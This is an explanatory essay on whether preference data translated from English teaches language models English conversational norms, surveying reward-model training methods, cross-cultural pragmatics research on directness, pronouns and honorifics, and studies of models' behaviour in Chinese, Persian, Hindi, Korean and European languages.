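# Do reward models trained on translated preference data carry English conversational norms into other languages?

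## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

Preference data consists of judgements that one answer to a question is better than another. Companies and research groups use it late in a language model's training to turn a system that can continue a text into one that answers people in a way they like. Most public preference data is in English. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, compared nine general-purpose collections released between April 2022 and March 2025, only two of which, Open Assistant and their own, cover more than one language. Developers who want a model to serve Japanese, German or Arabic speakers therefore often translate the English data and keep the original judgements.

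Critics of training on translated preference data hold that judgements made in English reflect English conversational norms, so the model writes correct Japanese in a tone that a Japanese reader finds wrong. Conversational norms are shared expectations about how to say something, as distinct from what is true or grammatical. Some concern directness, or how openly a response states a verdict, refusal, criticism or request. Others concern register, the level of formality, which German marks in its grammar with *du* and *Sie* and Japanese with honorifics. Others concern response structure, including whether the verdict comes first, whether the answer uses bullet points, how long it is and whether it closes with an offer of more help.

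Suppose a user pastes in a draft letter and asks, in Japanese or German, whether it is good. One response begins by saying that the letter is not ready, then lists three faults in bullets. Another first acknowledges the effort that went into the draft, then raises the same faults in prose, as points the user might want to reconsider. Both responses are accurate and grammatical. They differ only in manner, and readers in Osaka, Hamburg and Chicago may rank them differently.

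### From a judgement to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first train a model on example answers until it responds to questions instead of continuing them. They then collect preference pairs, each a prompt with two responses, one labelled better (chosen) and one worse (rejected), and train a reward model on them. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the response's score. Finally, developers use these scores to train the policy, the model that will answer users.

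The link between labels and scores is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(chosen preferred) = sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score. Suppose an English-speaking annotator chose the direct response to the draft letter, and the reward model gives it 1.5 and the softened response 0.5. From the difference of 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the direct response is preferred. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same result, because only the difference counts. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability, here 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the softened response, the same scores would give that choice a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31, and the training step would push the two scores much harder towards the opposite order.

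The label records which response the annotator chose, but not why, so the reward model has to learn from thousands of pairs which features of the text correlate with being chosen. Accuracy is one such feature, and a verdict in the first sentence can be another if annotators tended to choose responses that had one. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits among the biases that pass from annotators into preference data, and from there into the finished model.

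In the final step the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of itself from before this stage. The quantity to maximise is the average of

r(response) − β × (log-probability under the policy − log-probability under the frozen copy)

with β setting the strength of the penalty. A standard result gives the exact optimum: the policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. If the two letter responses were the only candidates and equally likely at the start, a score difference of 1 with β = 1 would make the policy choose the direct one 73 per cent of the time, just as the formula predicts for the annotators. With β = 0.5 the figure rises to 88 per cent. Real training stops short of the optimum, but the arithmetic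 shows how a moderate preference among annotators can turn into a near-uniform habit in the model.

Two common shortcuts are best-of-n sampling and direct preference optimization (DPO). Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, generates several responses and returns the one with the highest score. DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. A critic of translated data would have the same complaint about DPO, since it uses the same labels.

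### Four ways to obtain a reward in another language

The most literal solution is translation. *The Language Barrier* (2024), a study of safety training, describes an early example, a multilingual reward model trained on a mixture of translations of one English preference set, with the labels carried over. In a more recent example, *Language Chain in Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used English collection, and had OpenAI's gpt-5-chat translate them into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. They extended DPO to rank four responses to each prompt, with the translated chosen response first, the English chosen one second, the translated rejected one third and the English rejected one last. The order within each language therefore comes from the English labels, and the only new judgement is that an answer should be in the user's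 language.

The premise behind this is that translation preserves the relative quality of two texts. It is seldom stated, but *MuRating* (2025), a paper on selecting web text for early training rather than on chat, states it explicitly. The paper adds that comparisons survive translation better than individual scores do, because a small shift in tone or phrasing may change a score without changing the ranking. That argument is sensible if tone is noise, but tone is the only difference between the two responses for the draft letter, so the argument gives no assurance that their ranking would survive translation.

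A cheaper option leaves the data in English and applies the English-trained reward model directly to text in other languages. This is cross-lingual transfer, in which a model applies what it learned from data in one language to another, and it depends on an underlying language model that was trained on many languages. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) tested this on summarisation and open-ended dialogue and reported that it works. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) built on that result. Its policy generated 64 responses to each prompt in each language, and a reward model trained only on English preferences scored them. The top-scoring response became the chosen one, and the response whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the mean became the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues argue that the scores need not be comparable between languages,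 since DPO uses only the ranking within each language. They say this removes the need for annotation in every language.

Developers can also use a language model as a judge, giving it a prompt, two responses and instructions on how to compare them. The instructions that Lambert reproduces from MT-Bench, an influential chat evaluation, list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They do not mention politeness or formality, so how the judge treats those depends on its training. In practice, this method can overlap with translation. GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, so a developer who translates that collection is using a model's estimate of English preferences.

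The remaining possibility is native annotation, in which native speakers judge text in their own language. It costs the most, and large public examples are rare. The multilingual part of the data that Wang and colleagues released has 8,063 samples in 13 languages, and 30 per cent of the samples are in Chinese. They required annotators to be fluent in the language, which is close to native annotation but not quite the same.

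### The two positions

*The Multilingual RLHF Gap*, a February 2026 blog post by the company LILT, makes the critics' case in its broadest form. It says that models trained on translated preferences come out "grammatically correct but culturally hollow", like an English speaker who learned the language from a textbook. LILT argues that translated labels keep the dictionary meaning of a response but lose the tone a native speaker would have preferred. It also argues that reward models trained on English feedback judge other languages by English norms, and may reward a directness that American business culture values and the user's culture considers rude. According to the post, English feedback is so plentiful that it outweighs feedback in other languages, and no prompt can fully override a tone learned in this way. LILT sells native annotation and the post contains no data, so it is useful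 as a statement of the claim but not as evidence.

Wu and colleagues, by contrast, explain why transfer should work by assuming that good English responses are still good when translated into Spanish. In a footnote, they call this assumption weak, meaning that it requires little, but allow that people may judge responses differently across languages where culture-specific factors matter more.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The responses in most preference pairs differ in several ways, and one that contains a factual error will probably lose in any language. The assumption is doubtful only where manner decides which response is preferred. In some of those cases, the preference may reverse in another language. *M-RewardBench* (2024), a test set for reward models made by translating English pairs, reports cases in which the response preferred in English was no longer preferred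 in a human-verified version in another language. However, the test does not explicitly target cultural preferences, and a bad translation could also cause a reversal.

English habits can also carry over when translation reverses no preferences. In a hundred pairs like the draft letter, the direct response might also catch a fault that the softened one misses. English annotators would choose the direct response every time, and Japanese annotators reading the translations would agree, so every label would be correct in both languages. But the hundred preferred responses would also all open with a verdict and use bullets, and a reward model trained on them may learn to reward the bullets as well as the catching of the extra fault. Checking only whether labels stay correct after translation would not detect this.

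### Norms, fluency and cultural knowledge

LILT's post groups together complaints that require different evidence. Its objection to the "robotic" feel of AI text is mostly about fluency, meaning how much a text reads as if a native speaker wrote it, whatever its content. Translated training data can reduce fluency through translationese, the traces in wording and grammar that mark a text as translated. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) treat fluency as a problem in its own right and propose a training method, tested on Norwegian, that is meant to keep a model fluent even when its reward model is not. The method's success would be little evidence about manner, since an idiomatic Norwegian answer can still be too blunt or too effusive for its reader.

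Cultural knowledge is also distinct from conversational norms. A response to the draft letter that recommends an American date format to a German user gets a fact about German letters wrong, whatever its tone. Much of the work on cultural bias deals with such errors. Hashmat, Naseem and Raza (2026), in *Pak3H*, criticise translated test sets for spreading English biases and offer an Urdu alternative. Their annotators replaced "John" with "Ali", American driving rules with Pakistani ones, and Western holidays, brands and foods with local equivalents. They kept the structure of the instructions, and about 85 per cent of the 17,846 samples needed only translation and correction, not cultural adaptation. Even if all this were done well, an answer could still follow the English order of verdict, bullets and closing offer.

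The term "social norms" can cause a similar confusion. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduces a benchmark that covers commonsense knowledge, values, safety and linguistics across ten cultures. *CRISP* (2026) is closer to manners. It concerns situated propriety, and the earlier work it builds on has models judge whether a behaviour is appropriate in a concrete social scene. But a model may correctly explain that openly criticising a colleague would cause offence while openly criticising the user's letter in the same answer. Knowing a norm is a separate ability from following it, so testing whether a model knows a norm doesn't show whether its own replies follow it.

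### The steps of the claim

Put in full, the claim is a chain of six statements, and each of them could be false while the others hold.

1. Norms differ. Speakers of other languages expect a different degree of directness, a different register or a different structure from what English speakers expect in the same situation. If readers in Osaka and Chicago would choose the same response to the letter, nothing is lost by reusing the Chicago label.

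2. English labels contain these norms. Annotators must have favoured one manner consistently enough for a reward model to pick it up. Which manner is an open question. Lambert contrasts a brusque with a sympathetic reply to a user who is panicking about a presentation, and describes preference training as the stage that makes answers warm and engaging. English labels might therefore teach too much warmth for some readers and too much bluntness for others.

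3. The norms survive translation. Bullets and a verdict in the first line should come through almost any translation. Formality is less certain, because English "you" does not settle the choice between *du* and *Sie*, and a translator who puts both responses in the same register leaves the reward model no contrast to learn from. Direct transfer of an English-trained reward model skips this step.

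4. The reward model applies the norms to the other language. It must score the direct Japanese response higher because of its directness, and not merely because it prefers accurate answers in both languages.

5. The policy changes as a result. A strong penalty may hold it near its starting point. It may also have been direct before any reward training began, since the example answers of the first stage are often English or translated as well. An English-sounding model is therefore no proof that preference labels made it so.

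6. Native annotation would do better. This does not follow from the other five. Native speakers can only choose between the responses put in front of them, and if every candidate opens with a verdict and bullets, no label will favour an alternative. Instructions matter too. Wang and colleagues adapted their guidelines from an earlier project whose prompts were all in English, and asked annotators to justify each choice in 10 to 50 English words. For the multilingual samples they specifically told annotators to penalise answers in the wrong language, which is a rule about language choice and leaves tone to the annotator.

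## How much do conversational norms differ between languages?

An English preference label can be correct in another language even when the two languages' norms differ. If 90 per cent of English speakers and 60 per cent of Hebrew speakers prefer the softer of two phrasings, the English label is correct in both languages, but the preference is weaker in Hebrew. The label would be wrong only if most Hebrew speakers preferred the other phrasing. In the Bradley-Terry formula, 90 per cent corresponds to a score difference of 2.2 and 60 per cent to one of only 0.4, so a reward model fitted to the English choices would push a Hebrew-speaking model towards softness much more strongly than one fitted to Hebrew speakers' choices. Linguists have compared norms between languages for decades, but they have seldom distinguished weaker preferences from reversed ones.

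### Directness

The best-known measurements come from the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, whose studies Blum-Kulka, House and Kasper collected in *Cross-cultural pragmatics* (1989). A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as requesting, apologising or refusing. The project compared requests and apologies in Hebrew, German, Danish, Canadian French, Argentinian Spanish and several varieties of English. In a discourse-completion test, participants read a short description of a scene, such as a flatmate leaving the kitchen dirty, and a dialogue with one turn missing, then wrote what they would say. Using the same scenes for everyone makes the answers comparable across languages, but what people write may differ from what they would say in conversation.

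The researchers placed each request on a nine-step scale of directness. The scale starts with the imperative ("Clean up the kitchen"), followed by forms that openly state the request, an obligation or a wish ("I'd like you to clean up"). Conventionally indirect requests, such as "Could you clean up?", are in the middle. They are phrased as questions or suggestions but understood as requests. The scale ends with hints ("The kitchen is in a bit of a state"), where the listener has to infer that the speaker wants something.

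English speakers tended to make requests less directly than speakers of the other languages. Conventional indirectness and hints together made up 90 per cent of Australian requests, according to CARLA's *Australian English Requests*, a summary of the project's 1984 results by a language research centre at the University of Minnesota. Australian English was less direct than Hebrew, Canadian French and Argentinian Spanish. It was also less direct than American English, so norms vary among English speakers too. Australians also used more softening phrases, such as "I was wondering if you could possibly", than the Hebrew, French and Spanish speakers did. The languages differed only in degree, because conventional indirectness was the most common choice even in the more direct ones. It accounted for over half of requests in Hebrew and Argentinian Spanish, according to a teaching blog, *request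 strategies across languages* (2013).

These figures describe how people write their own requests, whereas annotators judge what someone else has written. In *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests*, Blum-Kulka studied such judgements and found that English and Hebrew speakers both considered conventional indirectness the most polite way to ask. Both ranked it above hints, even though hints are more indirect, which suggests that people do not enjoy having to work out what a speaker wants. Two groups can evidently differ in how often they soften a request and still agree on which version is most polite. If the same holds for other kinds of text, preference labels may transfer between languages better than speaking habits do.

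English most often appears as the softer language when it is compared with German. Juliane House, one of the project's three directors, compared German and English speakers in a series of studies and described the Germans as more direct, more explicit and more concerned with content than with the person addressed. In one of her examples, a shop assistant directs a customer to the right aisle with *Gehen Sie dort drüben hin* ("Go over there"). An English-speaking customer may find this rude, even though the polite pronoun *Sie* makes the sentence formal as well as direct. A reward model trained on English that had learned to penalise bare imperatives might also mark it down.

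A language's reputation for directness is a poor guide to how its speakers make requests in a particular situation. Linguists have often described Polish and Russian as languages in which direct requests are central and cause little offence. *Politeness and in-directness across cultures* (2009) compared them with English and German, using a completion test and a scenario common in earlier research. Speakers of all four languages strongly agreed on making the request in a conventionally indirect way. A preference pair built on the same scenario would probably have received the same label in all four languages.

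*A cross-cultural study of requests in Chinese and German* reports that German requests were more direct and less polite than Chinese ones. German is thus more direct than both English and Chinese, but that doesn't show whether Chinese is more or less direct than English, which is the comparison the critics' argument depends on.

A larger gap in this evidence is that it covers requests, which a chatbot seldom makes. A chatbot answers questions, gives advice, criticises drafts and refuses. Speakers of a language may soften requests but criticise bluntly, or the reverse, and norms for other speech acts can differ in kind as well as in degree. In CARLA's example of a dinner in Japan, an American guest would thank the host and praise the food. A Japanese guest may do that too, but Japanese speakers also expect an apology for the trouble caused, and warmer thanks would not replace it. For the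 draft letter from the previous section, rates of indirect requests are only a rough substitute for evidence of how people in each language expect a critic to behave.

### Pronouns and verb endings

Register differs more sharply between languages, because speakers of many languages must choose between a familiar and a polite word for "you", and English speakers don't. The standard account, Brown and Gilman's *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity* (1960), introduced the labels T and V for the familiar and polite forms in any language, from Latin *tu* and *vos*. German *du* and French *tu* are T, and *Sie* and *vous* are V.

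Brown and Gilman explained the choice between the familiar pronoun (T) and the polite one (V) by two relations between speakers, power and solidarity. Power is unequal, so for centuries a master said T to a servant and received V in return. Solidarity is mutual and depends on what two people have in common, such as family, profession or a shared task. They argued that solidarity had largely replaced power in French, German and Italian, so that both people now use the same pronoun, T if they are close and V if they are not.

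Their best evidence was a 28-item questionnaire that asked respondents how they would address different people, from a grandfather to a waiter. The respondents were 50 French, 20 German and 11 Italian students, all men from upper-middle-class families who had been in the United States for a year or less. The researchers looked at six relationships in which one person would once have said T and received V, including customer and waiter, officer and soldier, and parent and son. Only 11 per cent of French answers, 12 per cent of German ones and 27 per cent of Italian ones still followed that unequal pattern. The Italian figure is rough because it comes from only 11 people, and answers from wealthy young men are weak evidence about anyone else.

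Speakers of the three languages also differed in when they used T and V. Germans were more likely than the French to use T with a grandfather or an elder brother's wife, while the French were more likely than the Germans to use it with a fellow student or an office colleague. Italians were at least as likely to use T as either group on every question. A rule for when to use German *du* therefore won't always hold for French *tu*, even though both languages have a T and a V pronoun.

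English speakers also mark status with titles and first names, but they can leave these out. Brown and Gilman describe a new PhD who is unsure whether to call his former professor by first name and for a while just says "you". A French speaker can't avoid the choice this way, because even a command without a pronoun, such as *dites quelque chose* ("say something"), has a verb ending that shows the speaker has chosen *vous*.

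In Japanese and Korean, the choice of politeness level affects almost every sentence, even those that do not mention the listener. "I'll go" is *iku* in the plain Japanese style and *ikimasu* in the polite one. Japanese also has honorific verbs that raise the person being talked about and humble verbs that lower the speaker, so "go" can become *irassharu* when a customer goes and *mairu* when the speaker does. Korean grammars usually list six or more speech levels, which speakers mark on the verb at the end of the sentence, although everyday speech uses fewer. A writer can avoid choosing a level in a bullet point that ends on a noun, but not throughout a whole conversation.

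An English label does not determine these choices, just as it does not determine the choice between *du* and *Sie*. An annotator's preference for a chatty answer over a stiff one may carry over as a general preference for informality, but the actual form depends on the translator or the underlying language model.

### The order of a text

The idea that cultures organise texts differently goes back largely to Robert Kaplan, an American applied linguist. In a 1966 article, he examined several hundred English compositions by foreign students in the United States and sketched a typical paragraph for each of several language groups. In his sketches, English moved in a straight line from claim to support, "Oriental" writing spiralled around its subject, and the Romance languages allowed digressions. The article founded a field called contrastive rhetoric, and teachers of English reproduced the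 sketches for decades.

Kaplan's analysis of student essays is weak evidence about response structure. The students were writing in a foreign language, so an essay that wandered could reflect limited English or little training in composition rather than Chinese or Arabic rhetoric. The category "Oriental" grouped unrelated languages and traditions, and the straight line he drew for English described what American composition teachers asked for more than what Americans wrote. Critics said the approach stereotyped cultures and treated English as the norm, and Kaplan later conceded that he had overstated both the differences and his case. Even a corrected version of the theory would be about essays, and we can't tell from student essays whether a Korean reader asking a chatbot about a letter wants the verdict first, or minds bullets and a closing offer of help.

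### Variation within a language

Developers collect labels by language, but norms also vary within a language by place, age and circumstance. *Language and Dialectal Variation in Request Structures* (Ariail, 2015) found that speakers of Costa Rican Spanish and of southern US English both tended towards indirect requests on a completion test. Costa Rican Spanish therefore does not fit well with the contrast that the earlier project found between Argentinian Spanish and Australian English. The two studies used different participants and scoring, so they do not prove that Costa Ricans are more indirect than Argentinians, but they give good reason not to treat "Spanish" as one set of norms. German has similar divisions. *Communicative Styles in a Contact Situation* (Clyne, Fernandez and Muhr, 2003) asked Germans and Austrians who were married to each other how they thought their own side handled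 apologies and instructions. The study was small and concerned perceptions, not recorded speech.

Situation matters at least as much as language. The comparison of Chinese and German found that social and situational factors were among the most important influences on requests within each language, alongside the difference between the two. Personality also matters. *The Influence of Cultural Individualism-Collectivism, Self Construals, and Individual Values on Communication*, by Gudykunst, Matsumoto and colleagues, studied low-context communication, in which speakers state their meaning explicitly. It found that a country's individualism affected this style partly through individual values and through how independent of others people saw themselves. Nationality therefore predicts a person's style imperfectly, and two annotators from Seoul may disagree about tone for the same reasons that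 an annotator from Seoul and one from Sydney do.

Pronoun norms in particular vary with age and change over time. Brown and Gilman's informants reported that young people were extending the familiar pronoun (T) to more relationships, including fellow workers and people who shared a hobby or a trip. Political events can change usage faster. French revolutionaries demanded universal *tu* in 1793, but the polite pronoun returned once enthusiasm faded. The French army began to require officers to say *vous* to enlisted men only after the Second World War. Because the rule for choosing between the two pronouns can change within one career, even when both pronouns survive for centuries, labels that native speakers supply today will also become outdated.

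### What people want from a machine

All of this concerns how people talk to each other, and they may not expect the same from a machine. Much politeness protects the listener's standing in front of someone whose opinion matters. A user may feel less embarrassed when software calls the letter weak than when a colleague does, and so may want a blunter answer from software. But users might also expect ordinary manners from anything that talks.

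The most informative test here is *What Causes the Differences in Communication Styles?* (2018), which predates modern chatbots. Miehle, Minker and Ultes recruited 339 people online in Germany, the United Kingdom, Poland, Russia and Spain. Participants read three dialogues with an imaginary assistant called Kristina, and at each turn chose among four replies that were direct or indirect and elaborate or concise. When asked about the weather, Kristina could say "It will rain" (direct and concise), "You should take an umbrella" (indirect and concise), or a longer version of either. Native speakers translated the material into each language, and the researchers checked the translations by back-translation.

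The table gives the share of choices that went to direct and to elaborate replies, by language and by Kristina's role.

| Group | Direct (%) | Elaborate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 65.4 | 67.6 |
| English | 67.1 | 73.1 |
| Polish | 68.3 | 70.8 |
| Russian | 66.7 | 72.5 |
| Spanish | 66.9 | 82.3 |
| Companion (small talk) | 74.4 | 72.9 |
| Expert (bathing a baby) | 51.3 | 86.1 |
| Personal assistant (a patient's sleeping habits) | 70.2 | 65.9 |

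Directness varied by about 3 points between languages and by 23 points between roles. If each choice were an independent draw at these rates, two Germans would agree on direct or indirect about 55 per cent of the time, and a German and a Pole about 56 per cent. Replacing a Polish annotator with a German one would therefore make almost no difference for this kind of directness. For length, however, Spanish participants chose the elaborate reply significantly more often than average and German participants significantly less often, although clear majorities in both countries preferred it.

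The study has limits that matter for the claim about preference labels. It measured directness by whether Kristina states a fact, such as rain, or leaves the user to infer it. It did not test criticism or refusal, where directness can hurt someone's feelings. Topic and wording changed along with the role, so the role may not explain the 23 points. The five countries are all European. An earlier experiment by Miehle and colleagues compared Germany with Japan and did find differences in what users wanted from a dialogue system, though not all of them were in the direction that theories of national culture predicted. Finally, every participant chose among translations of the same four replies, so the study could not show whether a Spanish speaker, for example, would have phrased the answer differently.

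The experiment did not vary the pronoun or speech level in Kristina's replies, so the results do not show whether a German user wants *du* or *Sie* from an assistant. Brown and Gilman's theory supports either choice. A chatbot shares no family, school or profession with its user, which favours *Sie*. But they also observed that a common task was becoming sufficient grounds for T, and a user who spends an afternoon debugging code with an assistant arguably shares a task with it. Their rule of reciprocity suggests returning whatever pronoun the user chose by default. This default is harder to apply in Korean and Japanese, where older patterns of unequal address survive. A customer may use plain forms to a shop assistant who has to answer politely, so a chatbot that copied the customer's level would be making a mistake.

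### Which differences could make a label wrong

European languages differ in directness, but mostly not enough to reverse a preference label. In the request data, the same broad strategy was most common in both the more direct and the less direct languages, and in the Kristina study the majorities matched almost exactly. For these languages, the more likely harm is exaggeration, with a strong English preference treated as equally strong elsewhere. Averages may still hide reversals in individual scenes, and the German shop assistant's imperative is a plausible example.

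The case that conversational norms differ from English is stronger for Japanese and Korean, though it rests more on grammar and convention than on measured preferences. A Japanese response can be accurate, helpful and well organised and still fail because it addresses a customer in plain forms or omits an expected apology. A Japanese annotator could reasonably prefer the version with the apology even if an English annotator preferred the one without it for being shorter. This research does not show how often such differences determine which response annotators choose.

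The linguistic evidence is weakest on structure. Kaplan's sketches cannot show that readers of any language would reject an answer that starts with its conclusion. Spanish and German users differed by 15 points on length, but both groups had the same overall preference.

Register is the clearest difference, but separate labels for each language would not be enough to determine which register is right. The pronoun that suits a German bank's assistant may be wrong for a German games company's, so annotators would need to know who is speaking to whom to judge which response is better.

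## Do today's models show English conversational habits in other languages?

Language models carry English habits of grammar and vocabulary into other languages. There is less evidence that they also carry over English conversational norms. Few studies measure the tone, register or structure of models' responses, and fewer compare the results with what native speakers expect.

### English grammar in Chinese sentences

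Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, all small by current standards. Each model wrote descriptions of 3,722 Wikipedia topics in English, French and Chinese, and the researchers compared these with the human-written articles. They chose Wikipedia because its editors write natively about the same topics in all three languages, whereas most parallel texts are translations, which read differently from native writing.

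Their measure of vocabulary, lexical divergence, compares how often each word occurs in the model's text and in the human text:

divergence = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

P and Q are the two sets of word frequencies, and M is their average. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set is from another and is zero when they are identical. Suppose native writers use two synonyms equally often, while a model uses one of them 90 per cent of the time. With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.15, or 15 per cent.

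Syntactic divergence measures how much sentence structure differs between human and model text. A parser turns each sentence into a tree that shows which words depend on which others, and the researchers score how many local patterns each pair of trees shares. They add the average score for pairs of human sentences to the average for pairs of model sentences, then subtract twice the average for pairs with one sentence from each group. The result is zero if both groups contain the same mix of structures.

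The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B as percentages. The human columns compare one set of human texts with another, so they show how much divergence to expect between native writers.

| Language | Lexical, model | Lexical, human | Syntactic, model | Syntactic, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.79 | 23.07 | 16.80 | 3.53 |
| French | 31.52 | 24.25 | 11.27 | 3.22 |
| Chinese | 33.29 | 25.91 | 10.32 | 2.93 |

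Llama's lexical divergence exceeded the human baseline by about 7 points in French and Chinese and by about 4 in English. These figures don't prove that Llama has an English accent, because its Chinese could differ from native Chinese without being any closer to English. Its syntactic divergence was lower in Chinese than in English, but that isn't evidence against an accent. Guo and colleagues warn that syntactic values are not comparable between languages, because the grammatical scheme behind the parser describes some languages in more detail than others.

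Word patterns are better evidence of direction. English needs "and" between two adjectives where Chinese often omits it. In 40,000 three-word sequences, two adjectives joined by "and" occurred 37 times in native English, 4 times in native Chinese and 22 times in Llama's Chinese. A pronoun followed by an auxiliary and a verb, as in "he was named", occurred 175, 10 and 56 times respectively. The researchers picked these patterns as illustrations, so the counts do not show how strong the accent is overall. But Llama's Chinese also lay closer to human English than to native Chinese in a plot of sentence structures.

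All of this evidence concerns fluency rather than conversational habits. An encyclopedia entry isn't addressed to anyone in particular, so it can hardly be too blunt or too familiar, and the two measures do not separate tone from other differences in wording.

Guo and colleagues then tried to reduce the accent with DPO. The chosen responses were Chinese essays and answers from datasets originally written in Chinese. The rejected responses were the same texts after a model had translated them into English and back, which adds translationese. On question answering, Llama's syntactic divergence fell from 12.19 to 9.44, but its lexical divergence barely changed, from 28.05 to 28.01. Qwen2 was trained on rejected responses it had produced itself, and its syntactic divergence fell from 12.25 to 11.19 and its lexical divergence from 28.09 to 26.92. The gains on essays were mostly smaller, and in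 one case Llama's vocabulary became slightly less natural. Scores on a Chinese knowledge test did not fall. Preference pairs can evidently make a model's Chinese sound more native. A model could learn little about manner from these pairs, though, because an answer that opens with its verdict would still do so after both translations.

Human annotators would have struggled to supply such labels. Annotators in Guo and colleagues' study found it hard to judge naturalness from individual texts, because an English pattern looks odd only when it recurs across many. Some conversational habits may escape annotators for the same reason. A habit of closing with an offer of help, for example, becomes visible only over hundreds of answers.

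### Ritual politeness in Persian

Taarof is an Iranian system of ritual politeness in which people decline an offer before accepting it, or insist on paying even when, for example, a taxi driver says "Be my guest this time". *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 450 role-play scenarios built around this norm and checked by native speakers. About 70 per cent of the scenarios call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place. GPT-4 judged each response against a written description of the expected behaviour, and agreed with human judgements on 94 per cent of a sample of 50.

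The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian. In scenarios written in English and set in Iran, the models behaved as expected in 34 to 42 per cent of the cases that called for taarof. Native Persian speakers did so in 81.8 per cent, and people from outside the culture in 42.3 per cent. Where taarof was out of place, the models scored 76 to 93 per cent. Gohari Sadr and colleagues interpret this pattern as a bias towards Western directness. Given the human results, though, the models may simply be behaving like people who don't know the custom.

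The models scored much higher when prompted in Persian than in English. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent, GPT-4o gained 33 points, and the smallest gain was 11 points. A model that applied English norms in every language would not improve like this. DeepSeek still fell short of native speakers, but the lower scores come from English conversations about Iran, so they overstate the problem for someone who writes in Persian.

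A response can be polite in general and still break this norm. An automatic classifier rated 84.5 per cent of Llama 3's responses as polite or somewhat polite, yet only 41.7 per cent met Persian expectations. Thanking the driver and accepting the free ride, for example, would be a mistake in Iran, although it is polite in English. However, the models were playing passengers, employees and guests. An assistant rarely has to settle who pays, so these results don't show how an Iranian user would want a chatbot to criticise a letter.

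### Honorifics and speech levels

*Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), which describes a detector for machine-written Korean, says that models often collapse the language's speech levels into a single formal register. The detector therefore measures the share of formal sentences and how much the level varies. *LoCar* (2026), a test of in-car assistants, found that almost all models understood single requests well, but their control of honorifics varied much more. Neither finding clearly points to English influence, since English has no speech levels to copy. Uniform formality could just as well come from formal training text or a cautious default, which may be right for a company's customers.

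A study of Hindi and Bengali comes closer to isolating the effect of English. Speakers of both languages must choose between honorific and plain forms even when describing someone else, as in "she is a doctor". In *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) had six models write short descriptions either directly in the language or in English first and then translate them. In Hindi the models often used honorifics less than Wikipedia does, particularly when they translated. GPT-4o used them in 56.1 per cent of its translated descriptions of named subjects. The paper gives Wikipedia's rates as 77.9 per cent for Hindi and 86.6 per cent for Bengali in one place, and the reverse in another, but GPT-4o's rate is below both. The contradiction matters more for Bengali, because most models often exceeded the lower figure when they wrote directly, which would mean too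 much deference only if that figure is correct.

This suggests that going through English can lose marks of respect that Hindi requires. The labels are imperfect. GPT-4o assigned them, and they matched native speakers' labels on 93 per cent of Hindi articles and 85 per cent of Bengali ones. The study also covers only third-person description, so it doesn't show how models address their users.

For a chatbot, the directness of refusals and criticism matters more than how it describes celebrities. In J-PragEval, a Japanese test described in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), models choose how to complete a refusal in context. The wrong options include direct refusals that are grammatical but socially inappropriate. The test therefore separates knowledge of the norm from fluency, but it doesn't measure how a model refuses its own users. *Evaluating Modern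 Large Language Models on Low-Resource and Morphologically Rich Languages* (2025) is closer to ordinary use, with 45 dialogue scenarios in Cantonese, Japanese and Turkish. Human raters score cultural appropriateness, helpfulness and fluency separately. In one Japanese example, the model suggests how to apologise to a grandmother for not visiting.

### Advice, length and layout

Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, compared the advice that models give in English and in 12 other languages. They machine-translated 600 questions from an English-language forum, such as how to ask a father-in-law to stop entering the house unannounced. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered each one. In a separate task, the models chose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and taking a less direct route such as mediation. They chose confrontation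 34.1 per cent of the time in English and 28.8 per cent in the other languages. They chose the less direct route 52.0 per cent of the time in English and 57.6 per cent in the other languages.

The models therefore do not just give their English advice in translation. Won and Hu also had them answer in English while posing as native speakers of the other languages, and the rate of confrontation was 32.3 per cent, closer to the English figure. The advice changed more when the models worked in another language than when they only claimed to be native speakers of it.

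Won and Hu did not compare the answers with those of native speakers, so it is unknown whether 28.8 per cent is the right level. The figure also covers only the content of a model's advice, not its phrasing. Won and Hu did score how direct and formal the advice was, but GPT-4o assigned those scores after translation into English, which removes the pronouns and verb endings that mark formality in German or Korean.

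Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, measured the length and layout of responses in their original languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 12 prompts three times each in English, French, German, Italian, Romanian and Spanish. French responses averaged 266 words, English ones 213 and German ones 205. Word counts exaggerate the gap between German and the other languages because German writes compounds as single words. Lists appeared in 75 per cent of French responses, 72 per cent of English, Spanish and Italian ones, and 64 per cent of German and Romanian ones. With 36 responses per language, only three more English responses than German ones contained lists. Layout was much the same in all six languages. The model may have learned a single style from English, but similar preferences among readers of the six languages would produce the same result.

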